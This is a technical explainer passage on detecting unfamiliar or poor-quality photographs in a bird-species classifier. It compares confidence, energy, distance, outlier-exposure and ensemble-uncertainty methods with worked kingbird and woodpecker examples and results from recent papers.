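Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas use a classifier for American Crows and Common Ravens, two similar-looking black birds, to illustrate the difference between rejecting an invalid picture and noticing an unknown species. They tested both tasks on CUB, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species, training networks on 150 species and holding out the other 50 as unknown.

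One study compared a baseline, ODIN, with a system that first runs a detector trained to draw boxes around birds and their body parts. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature, changes the input slightly to raise the top-choice confidence, and uses the new confidence as its score.

The table gives the AUROC for each kind of outside picture. The number in brackets is the share of outside pictures the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the pictures it should.

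| Outside pictures | ODIN on the whole picture | With a bird detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 98.1% (9%) | 99.7% (under 1%) |
| Plants | 89.2% (51%) | 99.2% (3%) |
| Mammals | 82.8% (67%) | 92.7% (32%) |
| Unlisted birds | 76.9% (81%) | 86.6% (66%) |

To reject cars, plants and mammals, the system uses the detector's score, which is higher when a box is more likely to contain a bird. That score can't reject an unlisted bird, because the box does contain a bird. For the last row, the system uses the detector only to crop the head, torso and whole body, then applies ODIN to the features from all three crops. This helps, but the system still accepts two thirds of the unlisted birds.

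The Gray Kingbird shows why a species the classifier was never taught can be so hard to reject. Its belly is whitish, while Western, Cassin's, Couch's and Tropical Kingbirds all have yellow bellies, so a person can easily see that it is none of these four. But belly colour doesn't help to tell the four apart, so training a network only on them does little to make it use that feature. The network may instead rely on the tail, detect no white there, and split its probability between Couch's and Tropical Kingbirds, as it would for a real Couch's Kingbird.

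Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, measured how much such resemblance matters. CUB has labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They trained a network on 100 species and used the attributes to sort the other 100 into three groups by their similarity to the listed ones. The network correctly identified 86.2% of the test photographs of listed species. With its largest logit as the score, the AUROC for separating listed from unlisted birds was 88.3% for the least similar group and 79.3% for the other two groups combined. A random photograph of an unlisted bird from those two groups therefore scored higher than a random photograph of a listed bird about a fifth of the time.

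How closely the missing species resemble the listed ones seems to matter much more than how many are missing. On ImageNet, increasing the number of unlisted classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points, while choosing unlisted classes more similar to the listed ones lowered it by 5 to 6 points. A bird app may therefore have less trouble if it lacks a thousand species from another continent than if it lacks a single local lookalike.

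Vaze and colleagues also found that networks with higher accuracy on listed classes were generally better at recognising unlisted ones. Across the standard small benchmarks, the correlation was 0.95. On TinyImageNet, one of these benchmarks, better training raised the AUROC of the top-choice confidence from 57.7% to 82.7%, and switching to the largest logit added only 0.3 points. On ImageNet, across many network designs, the correlation was weaker, at 0.63 for the easier unlisted classes and 0.88 for the harder ones. Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas saw the same pattern on birds, so improving the classifier is probably a better first step than looking for a more sophisticated score.

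### Scores from the classifier's own output

The simplest method uses the top-choice confidence to detect unfamiliar pictures as well as wrong answers. Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced it as a baseline in 2016, and researchers still compare new methods with it. It needs only the classifier and a threshold. It misses the car because the classifier's confidence is too high. It also wrongly flags photograph B, the kingbird that could be a Couch's or a Tropical, because the confidence is low even though both species are on the list.

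The largest logit keeps information that softmax discards. Lowering every logit of photograph A by 10 left its probabilities unchanged, but it lowers the largest logit from 5 to −5. The energy score uses all the logits:

energy score = ln(e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Papers often give it the opposite sign. In the form above, a higher score means a more familiar picture.

| Photograph | Top-choice confidence | Largest logit | Energy score |
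|---|---|---|---|
| A: sharp Western Kingbird | 0.97 | 5.0 | 5.03 |
| B: Couch's or Tropical | 0.48 | 2.0 | 2.74 |
| A with every logit lowered by 10 | 0.97 | −5.0 | −4.97 |

Both new scores are far lower for the last row than for the other two, while the top-choice confidence can't separate that row from A. Photograph B's second strong candidate also raises its energy score somewhat. Computing either new score requires the logits, which some commercial services don't provide.

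These scores work because unfamiliar pictures tend to produce weaker features and therefore smaller logits. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. The usual training penalty depends only on the differences between logits, so the network could add 10 to all of them without changing the penalty. The scores also fail when an outside picture strongly matches a feature of a listed species, as the car did.

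### Distance from the training pictures

Other methods use the features themselves, the numbers that the network passes to its final layer. For each species, the developer averages the features of its training pictures. A new picture that lies far from all of these averages is probably unfamiliar. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much each feature normally varies:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

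where x holds the picture's features, μ the species average, and Σ describes how the features vary and depend on each other. Suppose there are two independent features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and a picture differs from the average by 2 on each. The first adds (2 ÷ 2)², or 1, to d², and the second adds (2 ÷ 0.5)², or 16. The picture is unusual mainly because of the second feature. The score is the distance to the nearest species average.

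This calculation works best if each species' features form a bell-shaped cloud. As *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) explains, a nearest-neighbour score avoids that assumption by measuring the distance to the closest training pictures. The developer then has to store the training pictures' features and search them for every upload.

A distance measure fails if the network gives a listed and an unlisted class the same features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it with dogs. The features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, because the network had never been trained to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

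### Training on outside examples

A developer can also train the network on pictures of things outside the list. In outlier exposure, the network learns to spread its probability evenly over the listed classes when it is shown such a picture, so the target for a squirrel would be 0.25 for each of the four kingbirds. The developer can instead add a class for "something else". Both methods need a collection of outside pictures, and *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that it is hard to find one that fully represents those the system will receive. Developers therefore use a large and varied collection as a stand-in.

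Hein and colleagues took random noise and scrambled training pictures, searched around each one for the version that gave the highest confidence, and trained the network to have low confidence on those versions. This also reduced its confidence on unrelated real pictures, with similar accuracy on the original task.

The choice of outside examples matters a great deal. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it often failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A "not a bird" class trained on cars and furniture might miss squirrels in the same way.

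Training on outside examples can also make the classifier worse at its main task. In another test by Li and colleagues, outlier exposure improved detection on most collections of unlisted classes, but accuracy on altered pictures of listed classes fell by more than 10%. A bird classifier trained this way might withhold the names of listed species more often when they are photographed in fog or unusual light.

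### A bird detector placed first

A detector also learns from examples of things that aren't birds, but the developer doesn't have to collect them because each training photograph already includes a background, such as branches, sky or grass. The detector does need a box around each bird in these photographs. People can draw the boxes, or a program can derive rough ones from the parts of the picture that a classifier responded to most.

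Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas's detector had the most trouble with other animals, which rarely appear in the background. It sometimes put confident boxes around squirrels, butterflies and spiders. With the rough boxes, its AUROC for spiders and insects was only about 78%, lower than ODIN's. Hand-drawn boxes, with separate ones for the head and torso, raised the AUROC to about 97%, because a spider on a web may look like a flying bird but doesn't have a bird's head.

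The detector can also reject real birds, so a rejection doesn't prove that there is no bird in the picture. At a fixed threshold, it rejected under 1% of the birds in NABirds, a collection of mostly well-focused photographs, but 5% or 14% of those from iNaturalist, depending on the kind of boxes used in training. Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas attribute this mostly to birds far from the camera.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

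Researchers now usually report separate results for "near" and "far" pictures of things outside the listed classes. Genç and colleagues (2026) describe near pictures as closer in meaning or appearance to the listed classes in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. For a bird classifier not taught the Gray Kingbird, a picture of one is near and a picture of a car is far.

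No score is best in every case. *RankOOD* (2025) reports the share of outside pictures each score accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of listed ones. Top-choice confidence accepted 55% of near pictures and 35% of far ones, ODIN accepted 67% and 34%, and the Mahalanobis distance accepted 79% and 62%. Top-choice confidence, the oldest and simplest of the three, was best on near pictures, and ODIN was best on far ones by one percentage point.

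*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compared 21 scores on eight networks and ranked them differently. Newer versions of the Mahalanobis distance were best for six of the networks, but they beat the second-best score by small margins, such as 2.1 and 2.8 points. With a threshold that accepted 95% of pictures of listed classes, every combination of network and score also accepted most pictures of unlisted ones. A developer who switches to a distance score because of one comparison might therefore get worse results, and should test the candidate scores on pictures from the intended users.

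All the classes of a bird classifier come from one domain, whereas general collections such as ImageNet mix animals, tools and vehicles. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied single-domain classifiers on eight collections. One test scored pictures by Mahalanobis distance, using the features of a separate network that served as the classifier's teacher. The score accepted only 1.09% of pictures from other domains but 81.21% of pictures of unlisted classes from the same domain. The paper calls the problem of detecting unlisted classes from the same domain "largely unsolved".

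Another approach uses a model that links pictures to text. It compares a photograph with the names of the listed classes and with a vocabulary of outside words, and treats the photograph as unfamiliar if an outside word fits better. These systems also do much better on pictures far from the listed classes than on near ones. One in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) wrongly accepted 18% of texture pictures but 61% of pictures from a harder collection of near classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* suggests that the choice and size of the outside vocabulary matter most.

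A multimodal language model can also propose the outside words, as in *Vision Also You Need* (2026). Its tests included the CUB birds only in the experiments on far pictures, where the outside set came from collections such as textures and places. Such results are weak evidence of how well the method would detect unlisted birds. For that, the vocabulary would need to include the names of the missing species, and the model would have to be able to tell those species from the listed ones.

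### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that all scores from a classifier trained only on listed classes have the same basic fault, which is that they don't directly measure whether a picture comes from outside the list. The top-choice confidence, the largest logit and the energy score measure how strongly the picture favours the listed classes, and distance scores measure how unusual its features are. These methods work because such measurements often indicate whether the picture is from outside the list, but no better formula can make them do so in every case.

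Confidence-based scores can wrongly reject pictures of listed classes and wrongly accept pictures from outside them. Some ImageNet pictures contain objects from several listed classes, so the network's confidence in its top choice is low. The scores separated these pictures from outside ones with an AUROC of only about 60%, where guessing gives 50%. They did no better than guessing at separating striped textures from listed objects, because the networks were equally confident about both. With a threshold that accepted 95% of listed pictures, the scores accepted over 60% of outside pictures on average across 14 networks and several outside collections.

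To test whether a better score could fix this, Li and colleagues trained a simple model to tell listed pictures from outside ones using the network's features. A real developer couldn't do this without knowing the outside pictures in advance, so the result is a rough upper limit for distance scores. On one difficult collection, the model's AUROC was still more than 5 points short of perfect, even with features from the largest network, which was trained on a vast number of internet pictures. Those errors occur because the features don't separate the two groups.

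Much of the remaining error came from features that were irrelevant to the outside collection being tested. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average. However, the features that worked best for one outside collection made detection worse on others. For example, belly colour might help detect a Gray Kingbird but be useless for another flycatcher the classifier was never taught.

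Li and colleagues raise a similar objection to ensembles, which gave the best results for withholding wrong answers. A system can treat disagreement between an ensemble's networks as a sign of an unfamiliar picture. But the networks also disagree less as they get more training pictures of listed species, even though the number of unlisted species stays the same. In Li and colleagues' experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training data grew.

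*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), the only direct reply to this objection among recent papers, accepts most of it. The paper found that a widely used benchmark had included a class from the training data among the outside pictures, and that correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. Some reported failures may therefore be faults in the test. But the paper calls its finding complementary to the objection, and a corrected benchmark would still include dogs that share features with cats.

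Another approach is to estimate a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a picture is among outside pictures with how probable it is among listed ones. Zhang and Wischik defend this ratio in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, and Li and colleagues also derive it as the right quantity. But estimating it requires some model of the outside pictures, which brings back the problem of finding representative examples.

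How much the objection matters depends on what is outside the list. At a fixed feeder, most pictures without a bird show squirrels, cats, leaves or an empty perch. A developer can collect plenty of these and train a detector or an extra class to identify them directly. The objection is much stronger for unlisted birds, which are often unlisted because there are few photographs of them. Even for these birds, a score with an AUROC of 80% or 88% is far better than none, provided that nobody treats it as proof.

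### Most alarms can be false

A detector with good test results can still raise mostly false alarms if pictures from outside the domain are rare. Suppose users upload 10,000 photographs, of which 200 (2%) are outside the domain. If the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags 180 outside pictures and 490 pictures of listed birds, so only 27% of its 670 alarms are correct.

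The same detector does better or worse as the share of outside pictures changes.

| Share outside the domain | Outside pictures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18 | 499 | 3% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 89% |

AUROC doesn't show this, because it doesn't depend on how common outside pictures are. Many benchmarks also contain a far larger share of outside pictures than an app would receive. For instance, in their tests with pictures that didn't show birds, Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas used as many outside pictures as familiar ones, 1,000 of each.

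An alarm is 18 times as likely for an outside picture as for a listed one (0.90 ÷ 0.05). Multiplying the odds before the alarm, 2 to 98, by this likelihood ratio gives 36 to 98, so about 27% of alarms are right. The developer therefore needs to estimate the share of outside pictures by labelling a random sample of uploads. A sample of 500 with 10 outside pictures is consistent with a true share between about 1% and 3.7%, so the share of right alarms could be anywhere from 15% to 41%.

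Catching 90% is also optimistic for unlisted species. In the bird experiment by Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas, the best system caught only 34% of unlisted birds while wrongly flagging 5% of listed ones. If all 200 outside pictures showed unlisted birds, it would flag 68 of them along with 490 pictures of listed birds, so only 12% of the flagged pictures would show unlisted species.

Withholding the name can still be worthwhile when most alarms are false. This example uses the earlier penalties of 5 for a wrong name and 1 for withholding, and assumes that the classifier would misname 15% of the listed birds that the 90% detector flags. When 2% of uploads are outside the domain, naming all 670 flagged pictures would give a total penalty of about 1,270, compared with 670 for withholding. At 0.2%, naming the 517 flagged pictures would give about 460, compared with 517 for withholding, so the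 system should ignore the alarm. Telling photographers that their picture is outside the domain needs stronger evidence than withholding the name. If the app tells all 670 photographers that their picture shows something it doesn't cover, it will be wrong for 490 of them.

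## Telling poor photographs and unfamiliar subjects apart in one system

An app that withholds a bird's name can explain why to the photographer only if it can distinguish a poor photograph from a species missing from its list. A single confidence score can't separate these two cases, even when it is averaged over several classifiers.

In an invented example, two classifiers can choose only between the Downy Woodpecker and the Hairy Woodpecker, which look alike but differ in size and bill length. For a blurred photograph of a woodpecker, both classifiers give each species a probability of 0.5. For a sharp photograph of a third woodpecker species, one classifier gives the Downy a probability of 1 and the other gives the Hairy a probability of 1. Averaging the two classifiers' probabilities gives each species 0.5 for both photographs, so any threshold on the averaged confidence treats the photographs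 alike.

### Two classifiers that agree or disagree

The difference shows up in the entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split between two species and 0 for certainty. There are two ways to calculate it for a group of classifiers:

total entropy = entropy of the classifiers' averaged probabilities

average entropy = average of the entropies of the individual classifiers

| Photograph | Classifier 1 (Downy, Hairy) | Classifier 2 (Downy, Hairy) | Total entropy | Average entropy | Difference |
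|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred woodpecker | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Unlisted woodpecker | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The average entropy is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the photograph itself and would remain however much the classifiers learned. The difference is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what they have learned. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the first to several doctors who are each too unsure to make a diagnosis, and the second to several doctors who make contradictory diagnoses.

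Aleatoric uncertainty can still shrink if the system gets a different kind of information. Heiss and colleagues give the example of using a house's price and size to predict whether it will sell within a month, where adding its location removes much of the doubt. For a photograph that could show either a Couch's or a Tropical Kingbird, a recording of the bird's call would also remove much of the doubt.

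The calculation needs at least two classifiers, because with only one the total and average entropy are always equal. In principle, a system could request a better photograph when the average entropy is high and report an unfamiliar subject when the difference between total and average entropy is high.

### Ambiguous faces and unfamiliar pictures

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, built such a system for facial expressions. They trained five networks to sort faces into eight emotions, using a collection in which ten people had voted on each picture. If the difference is above one threshold, the system rejects the picture as unfamiliar. If only the average entropy is too high, it reports the face as ambiguous. Otherwise it names the emotion. (The paper is inconsistent about whether a person should review the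 ambiguous faces or the rejected pictures.)

They checked the average entropy against disagreement among the voters, and the difference against pictures they had damaged with blur, noise and the like. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if two measures rank the pictures in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Test | Average entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with disagreement among voters | 0.66 | 0.59 |
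| AUROC for telling damaged pictures from undamaged ones | 58.7% | 59.9% |

Each measure was better at its own task, but the margins were small, particularly for damaged pictures. The difference had an average AUROC of 69.9% at the highest level of damage, compared with 66.3% for a single network's top-choice confidence. It did worse than that confidence when a block covered the middle of the face.

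The main test used equal numbers of damaged and undamaged pictures. With thresholds that rejected 70% of the damaged ones, the difference kept 18% of the ambiguous faces and the top-choice confidence kept 9.8%. Inoshita and Ueno emphasise that the difference kept about 1.8 times as many, but rejecting 70% of all pictures at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. Both scores therefore rejected ambiguous faces more often than chance would, and their AUROCs, 42% and 38%, are below the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier trained to combine several such scores reached an AUROC of 48% on kinds of damage it hadn't seen.

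The study gives good evidence that a single threshold mixes up poor photographs and unfamiliar subjects, but little evidence that a second threshold separates them. If the only aim is to avoid wrong answers, the split may not justify using five networks, because top-choice confidence did slightly better than the difference on that task.

The results are also hard to apply to birds. Most of the "unfamiliar" pictures were damaged copies of ordinary faces, and the bird equivalent is a blurred photograph of a listed species. A bird app built this way might report a blurred Western Kingbird as a species it doesn't cover. The study included 176 pictures without a face, the equivalent of the squirrel, and the difference detected these with an AUROC of 75%. But the study had no pictures that clearly expressed an emotion missing from the list, which would be the equivalent of the Gray Kingbird.

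Ten people may disagree about a face because its expression has no single right answer, but a kingbird always belongs to one species. If voters disagree about which one, either the photograph shows too little or some of them don't know kingbirds well.

### Pictures to name, refuse or be unsure about

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *VisAlign*, tested both reasons for withholding an answer in one collection. It has ten classes, all of them mammals, and 900 test pictures in three groups:

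- 300 clear pictures that a model must label, including animals in odd surroundings and pictures with slight changes meant to fool a network;
- 400 that it must refuse, including trucks, close relatives such as a donkey in place of a zebra, drawings, and invented creatures with the head of an elephant and the body of a zebra;
- 200 cropped or degraded pictures about which it may be uncertain.

For the uncertain group, 134 people judged each picture online. They could choose one of the ten mammals or "none of these, uncertain or unrecognisable". Each person also saw ten check pictures that called for this last option, and Lee and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who chose a mammal for any of them. If 94 people choose "zebra" and the other 40 decline to name an animal, the ideal model gives "zebra" a probability of about 0.7 and withholding about 0.3.

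The score is the distance between the model's probabilities and the human ones, where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. These results are for one of the five network designs, trained only on the ten mammals.

| Basis for withholding | Clear listed mammals | Other subjects | Close relatives | Degraded pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
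| Ensemble of five networks | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Distance to nearest training pictures | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

None of the methods did well on all three groups. Entropy was best on clear pictures and worst on the rest, while nearest-neighbour distance was worst on clear pictures and best on the rest. (The paper's discussion describes the opposite pattern, but lower distances are better.)

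Training on ImageNet first helped some of the networks a great deal. For another design, when entropy was used to decide whether to withhold an answer, the distance fell from 0.79 to 0.21 on other subjects, from 0.79 to 0.44 on close relatives and from 0.67 to 0.26 on degraded pictures. Part of this gain may be specific to the test, because many of the other subjects also came from ImageNet, so the network had already learned about such things. For a bird app, this suggests starting from a network trained on many more species than the app will list.

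VisAlign has a second score that counts both kinds of mistake. A model gets 1 point for correctly naming a picture it should name or for withholding on one it should refuse. It gets 0 points for withholding on a picture it should have named, and loses c points for a wrong name. A degraded picture counts as one to name if more than half of the people recognised the animal.

Lee and colleagues set c at 0, 450 and 900, and nearly all the scores at the two higher values are negative. Comparing the scores at different values of c gives the underlying counts. The network in the table, with the nearest-neighbour distance, made 526 right decisions and gave 257 wrong names. With c at 5, the penalty used for birds in earlier examples, it would score 526 − 5 × 257, or −759. The same design, first trained on ImageNet, made 732 right decisions and gave 76 wrong names, so it would score 352. A system that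 refused every picture would score at least 400. Both networks would probably score higher with thresholds chosen for a penalty of 5, and few apps receive this many pictures that call for a refusal.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can tell a poor photograph from an unfamiliar subject, because the people who judged the degraded pictures had the same option for an animal they couldn't make out and for one that wasn't on the list.

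### Do the two parts measure different things?

Splitting the entropy is useful only if its two parts vary separately, but on photographs they mostly rise and fall together. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, calculated both parts for twelve methods, including ensembles. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. With correlations that high, a threshold on the difference rejects nearly the same pictures as a threshold on the average entropy.

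Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous pictures are rarer in ImageNet and the networks have learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues use a related formula to estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, so the method seems to cause most of the problem.

Part of it is arithmetic. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small group of classifiers can't produce every combination of the two parts. Suppose four classifiers are certain that a bird is a Couch's Kingbird, and a fifth gives Couch's 0.9 and Tropical 0.1. The total entropy is 0.14 bits, made up of an average of 0.09 and a difference of 0.05. With five classifiers and two species, no other set of answers with the same total has a larger difference. So when the group as a whole is very confident, the difference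 must be the smaller part, whatever the picture shows.

This limit matters more for larger networks, which tend to be more confident. In Christensen and colleagues' experiments, the difference shrank to about 20% of the total entropy for the largest networks. They also held out three classes from each collection as unlisted classes, and the average entropy often detected these better than the difference did, although the theory suggests the opposite. Adding classifiers weakens the limit, because it applies only when the average entropy is at most 1/N bits for N classifiers, which is 0.2 bits for five and 0.1 for ten.

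The woodpecker example also assumes that classifiers disagree about an unlisted bird, but they may not. If both networks drift towards the same constant guess, as Kang and colleagues often observed with unfamiliar pictures, each gives an unlisted woodpecker 0.5 and 0.5, the same as the blurred one. If both rely on the same misleading feature, they confidently give the same wrong name, and both parts are zero.

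*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a further objection, that the difference isn't highest when the classifiers know nothing. For example, if the probabilities that many classifiers give to the Downy Woodpecker are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the total entropy is 1 bit and the classifiers' average entropy is 0.72 bits, so the difference is only 0.28 bits. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Tomov and colleagues, in which estimates of epistemic uncertainty became nearly random when the inputs were truly ambiguous.

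Poor photographs cause the most trouble for a bird app because they can be ambiguous and unfamiliar at once. Blur hides the marks that separate the species, and it also makes the picture unlike most of the training set. Adding blurred pictures to the training set would reduce only the unfamiliarity. Inoshita and Ueno found that ambiguity and unfamiliarity both rose as they damaged face pictures more heavily. Mucsányi and colleagues used damaged ImageNet pictures as their unfamiliar inputs, so a method that does well in their test may only be good at detecting damage.

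### Attempts to separate them

One way to tell poor photographs from unfamiliar subjects is to use a separate measure for each. Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with the Mahalanobis distance. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.15, and the distance was unrelated to human disagreement about the pictures. But the researchers had tuned the distance on the same kind and strength of image damage used in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the damage was one level stronger. For birds, the distance would also need to be tested on sharp photographs of unlisted species.

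Another reply is to train a separate part of the network for each kind of uncertainty. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, accept that no formula can recover both kinds from a single set of predicted probabilities, since different situations can lead to the same probabilities. In their design, one part learns to predict how much human labellers disagreed, and another the size of the model's errors. The correlation between the two estimates fell to about zero early in training, but stayed above 0.7 in the comparison methods.

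A low correlation between the two parts proves little by itself, because two random numbers are uncorrelated too. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also checked that each part measured what it was supposed to. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), which uses a similar design, reports a correlation of 0.78 between its aleatoric part and disagreement among labellers on one collection. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.048 between its two parts in object tracking, and its aleatoric part was higher when the tracked boxes fitted the objects less well.

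These results show that the two parts can be separated on at least some tasks. A bird app that copied the design of Mukherjee and colleagues would need several independent labels for each training photograph. The part that predicts errors would learn only from listed birds, so it might not predict an error for an unlisted bird such as a Gray Kingbird.

Heiss and colleagues keep the ordinary ensemble and correct its two parts separately. Their method, JUCAL, uses one constant as a temperature for each classifier and a second to stretch or shrink the differences between the classifiers' logits. Suppose two classifiers choose between Couch's and Tropical Kingbirds, the temperature is 1, and the second constant doubles the distance of each classifier's logits from their average.

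| Photograph | Couch's logit minus Tropical's | Average confidence | After doubling | New average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifiers agree | 2 and 2 | 0.88 | 2 and 2 | 0.88 |
| The classifiers disagree | 3 and 1 | 0.84 | 4 and 0 | 0.74 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the system names the bird in both photographs before the correction, but afterwards withholds the name for the one on which the classifiers disagree. A single temperature for the averaged probabilities can't do this without also lowering the confidence for the other photograph. On most of the twelve text collections tested, JUCAL ranked right answers above wrong ones better than a single temperature did. The epistemic part of the uncertainty usually shrank when the classifiers had more training data, as it should.

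JUCAL chooses both constants on a validation set of listed classes, though, so that data can't show how much disagreement to expect for unlisted ones. It also outputs a single set of probabilities, which helps decide whether to answer but doesn't identify the reason for withholding an answer.

The classifiers in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) come closest to what a photographer would want. They withhold an answer when the total uncertainty is too high and flag whether the aleatoric or the epistemic part is the cause. But most of the tests used outside pictures very different from the listed classes, such as clothing for a network trained on digits, so they give little evidence of how the classifiers would handle lookalike species.

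A bird app seems safer with separate scores for poor image quality and unfamiliar subjects, each tested on the kind of photograph it is meant to catch. Disagreement between classifiers can be an additional clue, but it is too weak a basis for deciding what to tell the photographer.

### One cost for both kinds of mistake

A system with two scores still has to make a single decision about whether to give a name. Chow's rule assumes that the true species is on the list. Xia and Bouganis, and later Narasimhan and colleagues, studied selective classification without that assumption. The system is then penalized for giving a listed bird the wrong name and for giving any name to a picture from outside the domain.

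Let q be the probability that the picture is outside the domain, and p the probability that the first choice is right if it isn't. The expected penalty for answering is

(penalty for misnaming a listed bird) × (1 − q) × (1 − p) + (penalty for naming an outside picture) × q

The system answers if the expected penalty for answering is less than the penalty for withholding. If both mistakes have a penalty of 5 and withholding has a penalty of 1, it answers when (1 − q) × p is above 0.8. Here are four invented photographs.

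| Photograph | p | q | Chance that the name is right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp Western Kingbird | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 | Answer |
| Couch's or Tropical Kingbird | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.47 | Withhold |
| Gray Kingbird, labelled Tropical | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.54 | Withhold |
| Cassin's Kingbird in an odd pose | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.79 | Withhold |

The Cassin's Kingbird would have passed two separate checks, such as p above 0.8 and q below 0.2. The joint rule withholds its name because the two moderate doubts are serious when combined.

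The two mistakes can also have different penalties. Suppose p is 0.97 and q is 0.05. With a penalty of 5 for both mistakes, answering has an expected penalty of 0.39, so the system gives the name. If naming an outside picture has a penalty of 20, perhaps because a rare visitor would go unnoticed, the expected penalty rises to 1.14 and the system withholds the name.

The hard part is estimating q, which depends on how common pictures from outside the domain are. For the detector in the earlier example, q after an alarm is about 0.27 if 2% of uploads are from outside the domain, but only about 0.03 if 0.2% are.

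The joint rule's output doesn't show why a name was withheld, so the system should also keep p and q. In the table, the rule withholds the name for both the Couch's or Tropical Kingbird and the Gray Kingbird, but only the Gray Kingbird has a high q. A score that merges p and q too early hides this difference. Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, average a model's confidence with a measure of how well the picture fits the training pictures of the chosen class. This average helps to catch wrong answers, as they intended. But a confidence of 0.98 with a fit of 0.20 gives the same average as 0.60 with 0.58, although the first pair suggests an unfamiliar subject and the second a doubtful choice between listed ones.

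### Four questions in order

To find the reason for withholding a name, a system can run four checks in order and stop at the first that fails. It checks whether the photograph contains a bird, whether that bird resembles the listed species, whether the picture shows enough detail to identify it, and whether one species scores clearly above the others.

Blur makes a listed bird look unfamiliar, so the system should account for a photograph's quality when comparing the bird with the list. Checking quality first is difficult because how much detail the photograph needs depends on the kind of bird it shows. A practical compromise is to calculate all the scores first and judge unfamiliarity only against photographs of similar quality.

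In this invented example, the photograph shows a Tropical Kingbird on a wire at dusk. The bird is slightly blurred and 140 pixels long. The app lists the usual four kingbirds and uses five networks.

1. Is there a bird? The detector draws a box with a score of 0.9, well above its cutoff of 0.5, so the system crops the picture and continues. The likely error here is to miss a small or distant bird. The opposite error, a confident box around a squirrel, is also possible.
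2. Is it like the listed birds? The picture is farther from the training pictures than 96% of the listed birds in the validation set, which is past the cutoff of 95%. Among validation photographs of similar size and sharpness, it is farther than only 70%, so the blur probably explains the distance and the system continues. Without that comparison, the likely error would be to tell the photographer that the app doesn't cover the species. A Gray Kingbird could also pass, since even the better system in Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas's tests accepted two thirds of unlisted birds.
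3. Does the picture show enough? A model trained on experts' judgements estimates an 85% chance that an expert could see the tail markings, and the cutoff is 70%. The likely error is to pass a picture that shows one mark but not another. Here the tail rules out Western and Cassin's Kingbirds, but the wing feathers that might separate Couch's from Tropical are too blurred.
4. Does one species lead? The average probabilities are 0.50 for Tropical, 0.44 for Couch's and 0.03 for each of the others. Even with a q of zero, the chance of a right name is far below 0.8, so the system withholds it. All five networks give nearly the same split, which suggests a lookalike pair and not an unlisted bird. The likely error is overconfidence. If the networks had all learned to associate wires at dusk with Couch's Kingbirds, they might have agreed on the wrong name.

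The system also rejects some good photographs at each question. If each question passes 95% of clear, identifiable photographs of listed birds, and the errors are independent, only 81% pass all four. The developer should therefore choose the four cutoffs together, on a validation set that includes poor photographs, unlisted birds and pictures without a bird, and compare the total penalty with that of a single confidence threshold.

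## What to return in place of a species name

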